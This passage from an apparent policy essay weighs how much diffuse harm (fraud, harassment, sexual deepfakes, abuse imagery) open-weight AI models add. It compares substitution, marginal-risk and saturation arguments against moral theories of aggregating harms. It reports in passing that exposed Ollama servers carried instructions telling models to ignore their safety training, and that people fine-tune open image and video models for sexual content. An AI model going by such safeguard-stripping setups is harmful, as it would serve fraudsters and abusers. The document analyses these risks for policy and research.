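
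The $28 million that complainants lost is also a poor measure of the harm, because stalking hurts people mainly through fear and distress, which official totals don't include. There is therefore no reliable figure for the total harm from online harassment, let alone for the part that involves AI text or open-weight models.

Someone who wants to send another person an insult or a threat can write it without a language model, so taking the model away would prevent very little. A model helps more when someone wants to run dozens of false accounts, each with its own style, or to abuse people in a language the harasser does not speak. Such campaigns could be serious for the victims, but without a count of them, text-based harassment adds little to the case for restricting weights. Most of the measurable AI harassment is sexual imagery, which other figures already cover.

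### What is known about the models criminals use

Companies that host closed models can monitor them for abuse, and several have published their findings. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* summarises their reports of criminal organisations and state-backed groups using these services for spam, phishing, disinformation and network intrusion despite the monitoring. No comparable reports exist for models that people run on their own machines.

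*Silent Brothers* is the main attempt to observe open models from outside. For the study, the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, to look for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, often without a password. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that were open in this way.

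Most of the machines were online only intermittently. About 23,000 of them, 13 per cent of the total, accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the sightings, while 36 per cent of machines appeared only once. The most common models were from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 families. Almost half the machines ran models that could call other software as well as write text. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, which used an earlier type of scan to test whether such machines respond to strangers, reports 10,600 public machines, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two harmless test questions.

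According to SentinelOne, a criminal who finds one of these machines can use it for free while the owner pays for the electricity, and no company is watching for abuse. That would suit spam and phishing, which need large volumes of text. The researchers also found at least 201 machines, about one in 870 of all those they found, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The true number may be higher, because they could read the instructions on only some machines. People also remove safeguards for lawful reasons, such as writing fiction or doing security research.

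The scans showed that criminals have access to a large supply of open models, but they did not record what anyone asked the models to write. They also cannot detect a fraudster who runs Ollama on its default settings, which is the simplest way to use it. The study therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the amount of fraud that open-weight models assist.

Secondary accounts have claimed more than the research they describe. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, SentinelOne and Censys found that hackers were exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The two companies' own write-up mostly describes these as things an attacker could do. Anyone who took the entry at face value would attribute a large share of fraud to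 open-weight models, but the study did not measure that share.

### Why the attribution fails earlier than for abuse imagery

The share of abuse imagery made with open-weight models is also unknown, but it is probably large among committed offenders, who avoid hosted services that might refuse or record their requests. The image itself may also show that AI made it, and possession is usually a crime whatever the owner intended.

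Fraudulent text has few of these features. A fraudster and an honest accounts clerk might both ask a model for a polite email telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed. The email is fraudulent only if the new account belongs to a thief, and the request doesn't show whose account it is. A closed service cannot refuse all such requests without becoming useless for office work. The fraudster therefore has much less reason to switch to an open model than someone who wants illegal images, and no one can tell from the finished email which kind of model wrote it.

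Fake videos and cloned voices fall somewhere between the two. The City of London Police found that investment fraud made up the largest share of AI-related reports, often with a video of a celebrity who appeared to endorse the scheme. Investment fraud also has by far the largest AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. A hosted service can try to block requests for a famous face or an unauthorised voice, which gives criminals more reason to look for a tool without such blocks. If open weights make a large difference to any kind of fraud, it is probably the kind that uses these fakes. But this is a guess, because neither the police nor the FBI has published a breakdown by model.

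The share of fraud that would not have happened without open weights is even harder to establish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which is about weapons and cyberattacks, notes that estimating marginal risk requires agreement on what offenders could do without the model, and that this baseline is difficult to set. For fraud, the baseline includes closed models, reusable scripts and a lot of human labour. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. These organisations could write persuasive messages without AI, though a model may let each worker reach more victims.

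Supporters of restriction reasonably reply that the evidence is missing partly because of open release, since no provider keeps a record of what a criminal does with a downloaded model at home. Even a thousand published cases involving closed services and only ten involving open models would be weak evidence of which group is larger. The lack of documented cases therefore doesn't prove that open weights play a small part in fraud.

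The reply still leaves the number unknown, however, and local use is not completely invisible. Researchers could read fraudsters' forums, as analysts have read child abusers' forums, and look for people advertising AI tools to criminals. The police could learn more from computers seized at scam centres, which may still hold the models the gang ran, the instructions it gave them and the messages it sent to victims.

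## How much of this harm would withholding a model prevent?

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that offenders would not have done with some other tool. Many of them would switch to an earlier open model, a poorly guarded hosted service or an ordinary photo editor, and the usual name for such a switch is substitution. If offenders would have used the new model in N incidents, and a share s of those incidents would have happened anyway, then

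harm prevented = N × (1 − s)

If s is the share of incidents that would happen anyway, withholding a model prevents 5,000 of 10,000 incidents when s is 50 per cent, but only 500 when it is 95 per cent. This share is higher when one model is withheld than when all open-weight models are, because an offender deprived of one open model can often use another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, so there is no agreed figure for s. But there is a widely used method for reasoning about it, and some evidence from image and video generators.

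### Sexual deepfakes in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the method from threat modelling in computer security. They worked through all six of its steps for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

The analyst first identifies the threat: who does the harm, how, and with what resources. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the offenders are individuals, or groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of public figures and people they know. The second step is to ask how much of this would continue without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and by 2020 a Telegram bot built on much simpler software had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The third step is to examine existing defences. Social networks can remove the images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates removal across several of them. But the older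 software behind the bot already ran on ordinary computers and had spread too widely for anyone to withdraw it.

Open image models add to this harm because users can fine-tune them on one person's face. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can make new pictures of that person. Kamachee and colleagues note that DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique released a month after Stable Diffusion, needed only three to five photographs. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a model is safe because it is hosted. Grok, a hosted model, later produced sexualized images of real people at users' request.

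The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it "generally not feasible" to stop them spreading. But they think removing specialised models and the images themselves is feasible and warranted. The last step is to state the assumptions, and the main one here is that offenders will keep misusing models already released, however good the safeguards on later ones.

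The analysis finds a considerable marginal risk but rejects non-proliferation as a remedy. These positions are consistent because open image models as a group added a lot to what Photoshop and the Telegram bot made possible, but one more may add very little when the others are already available.

The word "marginal" has caused confusion. In a reply on the website Normal Tech, the framework's creators had to explain that it does not mean the risk is small.

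Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covered every step. The study of phishing, for example, did not examine whether AI-written messages would get past email filters. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found a similar contrast. It cites several studies showing that the open release of image generators significantly increased non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM, while early tests found that chatbots from 2023 gave would-be bioweapon makers little beyond what they could find on the internet. At that time, the evidence of marginal risk was better for these diffuse harms than for the catastrophe people feared most. Anyone who wants to restrict models only for catastrophic risks therefore needs a further argument.

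### The saturation argument

That argument starts from the premise that most diffuse harms require little capability. If offenders can already cause a harm with the best public model, releasing a more capable one changes at most the speed, cost or convenience of the harm. If the harm requires the new model's added capability, the release makes it possible for the first time.

Models that can write a scam email or undress a person in a photograph are already public, and no one can recall them, so withholding a new model may prevent little of this harm. Public models may not yet be able to help an amateur through the hard parts of making a pathogen. If they can't, withholding the next model could prevent nearly all of the harm it would have caused, as long as nobody else releases an equivalent.

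The claim that offenders would simply use an older model needs checking. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, set out conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards without raising the total risk of misuse, because a competitor's equally capable model already lacks them. The same conditions apply to withholding:

- Offenders know that the other model exists and can do what they want.
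- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They would gain nothing from having both models.

Members of dark-web abuse forums easily meet the first two conditions because they advise each other on tools, but a fourteen-year-old may meet neither. Williams and colleagues think switching models is usually easy, though moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. For example, some people make sexual videos by creating a still with an image generator and animating it with a separate tool. So a new model can add risk even when it is no better than existing models at any single task.

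The other half of the argument, that catastrophic capability is not yet public, has become weaker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in dangerous biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A good score on such questions does not mean that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, but on this measure OpenAI's best closed model had hardly any lead left for withholding to preserve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by only several months.

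The contrast between the two kinds of harm is therefore temporary. If closed models have just reached a dangerous capability, open developers are likely to reach it within a year, and withholding works only if all of them withhold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives another reason to treat the most advanced models differently: the risks of older capabilities are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be new. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and adapt that it is mostly well-resourced groups that could misuse them. The newest large language model is therefore little extra help to a schoolboy with a laptop, though it might be very useful to a state or an organised gang.

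### What happened when Stability AI filtered its data

Stable Diffusion offers a rough test of the saturation argument because Stability AI changed its approach to sexual training images between versions. It trained version 1, released from August 2022, on web images that included pornography and some CSAM. For version 2, in November 2022, it filtered out adult content. Users complained, and the company appears to have trained the XL version of July 2023 on sexual images again, although the XL technical report does not discuss this.

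Kamachee and colleagues counted the adapted versions of each model on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned for sexual content. For each model, they give the number of sexual adaptations and the ratio of sexual to ordinary ones. Dividing the number by the ratio gives the approximate number of ordinary adaptations, which shows how popular the model was for other purposes.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | XL |
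|---|---|---|---|
| Training data filtered for adult content? | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to ordinary models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary models (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| Sexual models as a share of the total | 33% | 17% | 41% |

Version 2, which was filtered, has 199 times fewer sexual models than version 1, but it also has 81 times fewer ordinary models. The ratio of sexual to ordinary models fell by a factor of only 2.45, and 81 × 2.45 is about 199. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, version 2's general unpopularity accounts for about 83 per cent of the fall in sexual models, and the change in the ratio accounts for the other 17 per cent. If version 2 had attracted as many ordinary models as version 1 and kept its own ratio, it would have had about 15,100 sexual models,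 which is still a substantial 59 per cent fewer than version 1.

This calculation may understate the filter's effect, because the filter was one cause of version 2's unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual content. Another complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which would have put off people with no interest in pornography. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture or the community's tastes may also have contributed. The filter's effect on sexual use of version 2 could therefore be anywhere from modest to very large.

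Its effect on the total amount of sexual content was probably small, because version 1 was still available. Searches of Civitai for three sexual terms returned more than 179,000 results for version 1, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for XL. Users who wanted sexual images stayed with version 1 and got a better model, XL, eight months later. The saturation argument predicts this substitution. If Stability AI had withheld version 2 altogether, it would have removed only 186 of the 56,276 sexual models in the table, and their makers could have built many of those on version 1.

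By the same reasoning, though, withholding version 1, or filtering its training data, might have prevented a lot of abuse. When version 1 appeared, the comparable system was DALL-E 2, which OpenAI hosted behind filters, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. How much abuse withholding would have prevented depends on how soon another developer would have released a similar model, and the main training set, LAION-5B, was available to others. Withholding the first capable model delays offenders' access to one, and that delay prevents more harm when they have no good alternative in the meantime.

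The comparison has other limits. It counts models rather than victims, and much of the sexual content shows nobody real or people who consented. Version 1 also had longer to accumulate adaptations than its successors. And a developer's claim to have filtered its data doesn't guarantee the result seen with version 2. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence without details, that it had filtered the training data of its video model Wan 2.1 for sexual content, but the model became a favourite for making sexual videos.

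### Video reopened the question

In 2024 the saturation argument was weaker for video than for images. A defender could have said that anyone who wanted a fake nude image could already make one with an open generator, but video tools were still slow or unconvincing. The number of AI-generated abuse videos that the Internet Watch Foundation found did not rise sharply until 2025, when better open video models arrived.

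Kamachee and colleagues studied which of these models people used for sexual content. In October 2025 they listed ten families of open video models on Hugging Face that each had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They considered more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but could count mentions of each family on only a few. They settled on six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, along with Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models to evade moderation. They then compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the ordinary ones.

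Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x (40 per cent) and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion (46 per cent), together accounted for 86 per cent of the results in the sexual Reddit forums, compared with 40 per cent in the ordinary forums. Wan also made up 62 per cent of the sexual video models on Civitai and its archive, compared with 41 per cent of the ordinary ones.

Sexual use was concentrated in very few models, which suggests that the decisions of one or two developers can matter a great deal. There is weaker evidence that particular models attracted sexual use out of proportion to their popularity. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual ones and 91 per cent of the ordinary ones, almost the same share. The study also describes LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only one of its three measures supports this. By the other two,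 LTX-Video was much more popular for ordinary purposes.

The researchers could not safely or lawfully search for NCII, so they assumed that people use the same models for NCII as for sexual content in general. They covered only English-language sites, and searches for short names such as "Wan" or "SVD" may have picked up unrelated posts. All ten families were open, so the main comparison does not measure how much sexual video came from closed services. In a separate check, Grok's video generator accounted for 12.7 per cent of the sexual discussions in the Reddit sample. The team collected its data in November 2025, a month before the mass misuse of Grok's image editor.

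Even with these reservations, the study exposes a weakness in the saturation argument. Saturation applies to a particular kind of output at a particular quality, and a new medium can end it. A convincing fake video of a real person had a higher τ than a still picture, and the public models had not yet reached it. Withholding a capable video model in early 2025 would probably have prevented more harm than withholding another image generator. Now that Wan 2.x is on many private computers, withholding a similar model would prevent much less.

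### Is it too late to act?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that it is pointless for the next developer to be careful if existing models are already good enough for abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues reply first that obstacles deter people even when a determined offender can get around them. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if an easy-to-use tool won't produce them. They cite research on online piracy as evidence. Smith concluded in 2023 that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Danaher found in 2017 that people turn to legal sources when search engines rank pirate sites lower. The pirated copies were still online, but fewer casual users bothered to look for them.

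They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B came out in March 2022, and in December 2023 a researcher found CSAM in it. Its makers did not release a cleaned version until August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and some of those models remain in common use. A careless release also attracts a community that writes guides and builds simple apps around it, while a careful one encourages other developers to take similar precautions.

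The piracy evidence supports part of this reply. It shows that making existing material harder to find changes behaviour, which is a good reason for hosting sites to remove abusive models and for search engines to stop listing "nudify" apps. Withholding a new model, however, leaves the old ones as easy to find as before. The comparison is also imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the same film, while someone who can't find a nudify app has no lawful way to get what they wanted. Offenders might therefore give up more readily than pirates do, or they might search harder.

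Withholding a new model does create an obstacle if the model would have been easier to use or better known than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues make this point about terrorists, who might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they have never heard of. The point probably applies more strongly to teenagers. A well-publicised release that runs on a phone could reach people who would never have installed Stable Diffusion, and for them s could be well below 100 per cent. Among committed offenders, who already share models and instructions, s is probably close to 100 per cent unless the new model can do something the old ones can't.

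### Small steps that add up

Judging each model only by what it adds to the last one can let a large increase in risk through in small steps. Suppose a regulator permits any release that is at most 5 per cent more useful to offenders than the best model already public. Each release can then raise the baseline for the next. After 20 releases, the best public model could be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times as useful to offenders as the original baseline, and after 48 more than ten times as useful, even if every developer obeyed the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that risk across the field can rise in this way without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release against the previous one.

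OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, a standard that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes as a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. Each of these models became part of the baseline for judging later ones. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI promises in its framework that if it relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's model, it will still keep them stronger than the competitor's. That promise means little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

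*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that a developer can make any increase in risk acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, the total rises by 10 per cent a month. The first point is right, and the second is right for accidents, which grow with the number of people using unsafe models. But the second is doubtful for deliberate misuse, because an offender with ten equally good image generators is hardly more dangerous than an offender with one. For misuse, the increases add up only if each company improves on the last or the models complement each other.

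Williams and colleagues use a legal analogy to show why a tiny marginal contribution need not excuse anyone. A miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the miner would have fallen ill even without its contribution. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness the companies caused together.

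The usual remedy is to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, so that developers can no longer use earlier releases to excuse later ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. The choice varies. The glossary of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives existing non-AI technology as its example of a baseline, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts existing models as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of the opposite danger, that each company may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

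A fixed baseline still does not settle how much risk is too much. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* therefore says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk and measure cumulative risk against it. This is the best answer to the objection when risk has not yet reached a dangerous level, as may be the case with biological weapons. A regulator can then allow small increases in risk until the total approaches the limit, and refuse any more after that.

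A limit on total harm works less well when the tools are already public. If the tolerable level of sexual deepfakes is anywhere near zero, existing models passed it years ago, and the limit would forbid every later image generator, including those that add no harm. The accumulated harm is a good argument that someone should have stopped the releases early, but a ban today can prevent only the harm that future releases would add. For still images that may be little, since a picture that already passes for a photograph can't become much more convincing. One could instead limit the total harm that all releases after a given date may add. The LessWrong post mentions a permitted rate of increase, though its author had not seen anyone propose one. Enforcing such a limit would require knowing how much harm each model adds, and police, hotlines and hosting sites do not yet collect that information.

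## Can many smaller harms outweigh one catastrophe?

The answer depends on whether one may add together different people's losses. Some philosophers add every loss, however slight. Others compare one person's loss with another's and ignore the numbers. A middle group adds only losses that are serious enough compared with the gravest one at stake. On this view, the harms to victims of sexual abuse imagery could together outweigh some number of deaths, but the annoyance of spam could not, however many people it affected.

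A catastrophe is a sum of harms to separate people. If an engineered virus kills 10,000 people, each loses one life, as a murder victim does, and the event is worse than a murder mainly because more people die. Anyone who would restrict open weights only to prevent catastrophes is therefore already adding up harms to different people, and needs a reason to add up deaths but not cases of abuse.

### Adding up every harm

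Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, should accept that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that would spare enough people a mild headache. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, and some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations. Repeating this step through broken ankles and sprained ankles leads to a number of mild headaches that is worse than the death. The argument assumes that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if the mutilations are worse than the death, anything worse than the mutilations is also worse than the death.

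One could reject the argument by denying one of its steps, but then there must be some harm that no number of slightly lesser harms can outweigh. If that harm is death, a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. One could instead deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross imagines a driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If every option is worse than one of the others, the driver does wrong whatever he chooses.

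Norcross also points out that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A 50 mph limit on American highways would save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would probably die. A risk that small is in turn better than a day with a headache, so one death is better than five million headaches.

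The trouble with this view is that no single person suffers the combined harm. However many people have headaches, none of them has a complaint comparable to losing a life. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey that asked 532 people, mainly philosophy students and academics, whether enough cases of a lesser condition could take priority over saving a young adult's life. Only 4.1 per cent said yes for both paraplegia and headaches. The sample wasn't representative, and a majority can be wrong about ethics, but the result indicates that few people find full aggregation natural.

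Some invented numbers show how full aggregation would compare two of these harms. Suppose that spam wastes an hour for each of a million people, and that losing an hour this way is as bad as dying an hour sooner. The total is 114 years, or about what three people lose if they die with 40 years left to live. Suppose also that being depicted in abuse imagery is on average a hundredth as bad as one of those deaths. Ten thousand victims then count for as much as 100 deaths, which makes the abuse far worse than the spam. But a full aggregator also has to accept that spam would be just as bad as the abuse if it wasted an hour for each of 35 million people.

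### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding up smaller harms across people. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has up to an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because a moral principle must be justifiable to each person individually and no single viewer would lose anything close to what Jones is suffering. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that this matches commonly held convictions.

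A strict rule of one-to-one comparison would require saving one person from death rather than a million others from paralysis, because paralysis is less bad than death. Scanlon rejects so strict a rule. In a passage that Tomlin quotes in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Scanlon allows numbers to count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Tomlin notes that this concession is hard to fit into Scanlon's own theory, which rests on what each individual could object to.

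Strict one-to-one comparison gives one child depicted in abuse imagery priority over a million people who receive spam, and one death priority over ten thousand such children. It does little to support a catastrophic threshold, because each of 10,000 people killed by a virus has the same complaint as a lone murder victim. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally grave harms, which would favour saving the 10,000 over saving one other person. But that rule weighs deaths against deaths, whether or not they occur in one event.

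### Adding up only the harms that are close enough

The middle view is an attempt to keep what is plausible in both. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, from *Morality, Mortality* (1993), holds that some gains and losses are too small to count at all when other people have much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops the idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

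- Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
- Claims compete if one cannot satisfy them all.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
- A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
- One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

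Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough by asking whether a person could decently put it before a stranger's life. Someone who could either prevent their own paraplegia or cure a stranger's fatal illness may choose to prevent the paraplegia. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but morality doesn't require it. Nobody, however, may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Claims to be spared paraplegia are therefore relevant to a claim to be saved from death, and enough of them can outweigh it, but no number of headaches can. In the survey, 63.9 per cent of respondents gave this pair of answers.

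Public reaction to a health care decision in Oregon gives the view some support from outside philosophy. In 1990, officials ranking treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for the poor, recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for fatal appendicitis because they judged it more cost-effective. The public was outraged, as one would expect if most people don't accept that many minor harms can add up to outweigh a life.

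The middle view is weak because whether a claim counts depends on what else is at stake. Suppose that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, and that saving a billion fingers outweighs preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia, which outweighs saving one life. Someone choosing between the fingers and the paraplegia should save the fingers. If it then becomes possible to save one dying person instead, the finger claims stop counting and the right choice switches to preventing the paraplegia, even though this doesn't help the dying person. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise that rules out some of a person's options even if the person ends up breaking it for a better reason.

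Tomlin finds a problem that this reply doesn't solve, because it arises even with only two options when each group contains people with different injuries. Suppose a death weighs as much as 9.5 severe impairments, and ten mild impairments together weigh slightly more than one severe impairment. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. If the choice is between one dying person and ten people facing severe impairment, one should save the ten. Now suppose ten people facing mild impairment join each group. Those who join the dying person count, because they compete with severe impairments, but those who join the other group don't, because they compete with a death. The dying person's group now wins, although the additions to both groups were identical.

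One could instead measure every claim against the gravest one on either side. The extra people would then count for neither group, but adding a dying person to a group could, oddly, make that group less urgent to save. Suppose a thousand people with mild impairments outweigh fifty with severe ones. If a dying person joins the thousand, the mild claims no longer count, and the fifty take priority.

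These are serious objections to the middle view as a complete theory, and they matter in practice because any rule on AI models affects people with very different amounts at stake. They are weaker against its central judgement, that many trivial complaints should not outweigh a life. A policy that would be right even without counting the trivial harms avoids most of the difficulty.

### Where the middle view divides the diffuse harms

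The three theories give different answers for the two sets of victims:

| | A million people who receive spam | Ten thousand people depicted in abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Add every harm | Equal to about three deaths, on the invented figures | Equal to 100 deaths, on the invented figures |
| Compare one person with one person | A single death matters more | A single death matters more |
| Add only relevant harms | A single death matters more, however many people receive spam | May outweigh some number of deaths |

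The middle view therefore distinguishes among diffuse harms. Under Voorhoeve's test, the harm of abuse imagery counts against a stranger's death if the person depicted could decently choose to prevent the imagery instead of saving the stranger. A survivor plausibly could if offenders keep making new images of their abuse and they live with the lasting fear of recognition that many survivors describe. This is less likely for an adult whom somebody put in a bikini in one picture that a website deleted the same day. So perhaps only some of the ten thousand count.

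Fraud divides in the same way. Losing a pension can ruin the rest of a person's life, but for most people losing £20 to a fake shop cannot. Spam is more than an annoyance, because a few recipients will lose their savings to a scam. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about colds, which are trivial for nearly everyone but occasionally develop into a life-threatening lung infection, so treating colds can be a good way to prevent grave illness. The few people whom spam ruins have strong claims, but the million who delete it add nothing to those claims when lives are at stake.

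Catastrophes raise a further difficulty because they may never happen. Under full aggregation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills ten million of the world's eight billion people counts as 10,000 expected deaths. But each person's risk is only one in 800,000, about the size of risk that Norcross thinks is worth running to avoid a headache. Tomlin reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka refuses to add up many people's low risks of death to outweigh one person's certainty of serious harm. On that approach, protecting children whom offenders are certain to depict could take priority over protecting the whole world from an unlikely pandemic, which would reverse the usual case for catastrophic thresholds.

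The obvious reply is that if the pandemic does happen, ten million particular people will die, and it shouldn't matter that nobody can name them yet. In a case from Norcross that supports this, accidents have killed almost everyone in New York, and a governor kills the few survivors, either by finding them one by one or by bombing the city without learning who they are. The victims' anonymity doesn't make the bombing any better. This seems right, so a small chance of an enormous number of deaths can still matter a great deal, but that is no reason to ignore the abuse.

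A government seldom has to choose between preventing a pandemic and preventing abuse imagery, since withholding a model might help with both. The victims' claims compete instead with those of people who want to use the model. If most of these users would lose only some convenience, the middle view would not let their losses add up to outweigh a grave injury to a child. This is a demanding view, since the same reasoning would require much lower speed limits. Some users also have more than convenience at stake, and a victim's claim to have a model withheld is weaker if the offender would probably use another one. Opponents of restriction who add up small benefits to millions of users must also add up small harms to be consistent.

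### When no single act makes a difference

The harms discussed so far have been separate injuries. In other cases, each act seems harmless and only the total does damage. Legal theorists call these harms accumulative, and Joel Feinberg discussed them in *Harm to Others* (1984). Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, give the example of households throwing rubbish into a river. One household's rubbish endangers nobody's health, but rubbish from enough households does. A government can reasonably forbid everyone to throw rubbish in, even though the rule will catch some people whose rubbish would have done no harm.

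Derek Parfit gave a more extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button once. Each press raises the current in machines attached to a thousand victims by too little for any victim to notice. After all the presses, every victim is in severe pain. Each torturer can say that nobody would have felt any different if he had not pressed his button. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself.

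The single presses may make a difference. Norcross raises this possibility about a related puzzle by Warren Quinn, in which a man accepts $10,000 for each imperceptible rise in an electric current until he is in agony. The man isn't screaming at the lowest setting and is screaming a lot at the highest, so some of the steps between must have changed something, whether or not he could tell. If the same is true of the presses, the harmless torturers were each doing a little harm, or at least risking it.

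A developer who says that one more open image generator changes nothing is making the same excuse as the torturers in Parfit's case. If every developer acts on that excuse, their releases can together change a great deal. It is therefore reasonable to consider the releases as a whole, even when no single one stands out.

But the thousandth press raises the current as much as the first, while an image generator that duplicates existing ones adds almost no harm. The analogy therefore holds only for releases that improve on earlier ones or complement them. It also doesn't fit most of the individual crimes. For example, a man who makes a sexual image of a colleague harms her perceptibly, whatever anyone else does.

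Harassment by many accounts fits Parfit's case much better. One insult may be forgettable, but ten thousand can make someone afraid to leave the house. The circulation of abuse images is somewhat similar, since each further copy may add only slightly to what the victim already suffers. The middle view can count these totals. It limits adding harms across different people, but all the insults fall on one person, who has a single strong claim.

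### Responsibility for what strangers do

Torturers also differ from developers in that they do the harm themselves. After a developer releases a model, somebody else must decide to commit a crime before there is a victim. Andreas von Hirsch discussed such cases in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) and, with Andrew Simester, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). They call a harm remote when it depends on contingencies like this, and use the term "fair imputation" for the question of when the law can fairly hold the earlier person responsible.

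Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, sets out Simester and von Hirsch's reasoning. A legislator would ordinarily weigh how grave and likely the harm is against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, then check that a ban would not violate rights such as privacy or free expression. Simester and von Hirsch think this is not enough when the harm depends on a stranger's choice. They argue that people are separate agents, responsible for their own acts, so a mere likelihood that others will do wrong doesn't justify punishing someone who made it easier. That person must have some "normative involvement" in the crime, for example by encouraging it or advising on how to commit it, and merely doing something that others may copy doesn't qualify.

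For products, they look at the core function. Cars have legitimate uses, so selling one does not involve the seller in a bank robber's getaway. A military flamethrower has no such use, so someone who supplies one to the public is helping with whatever the buyer does. In borderline cases, they would also require that the supplier intended the criminal use.

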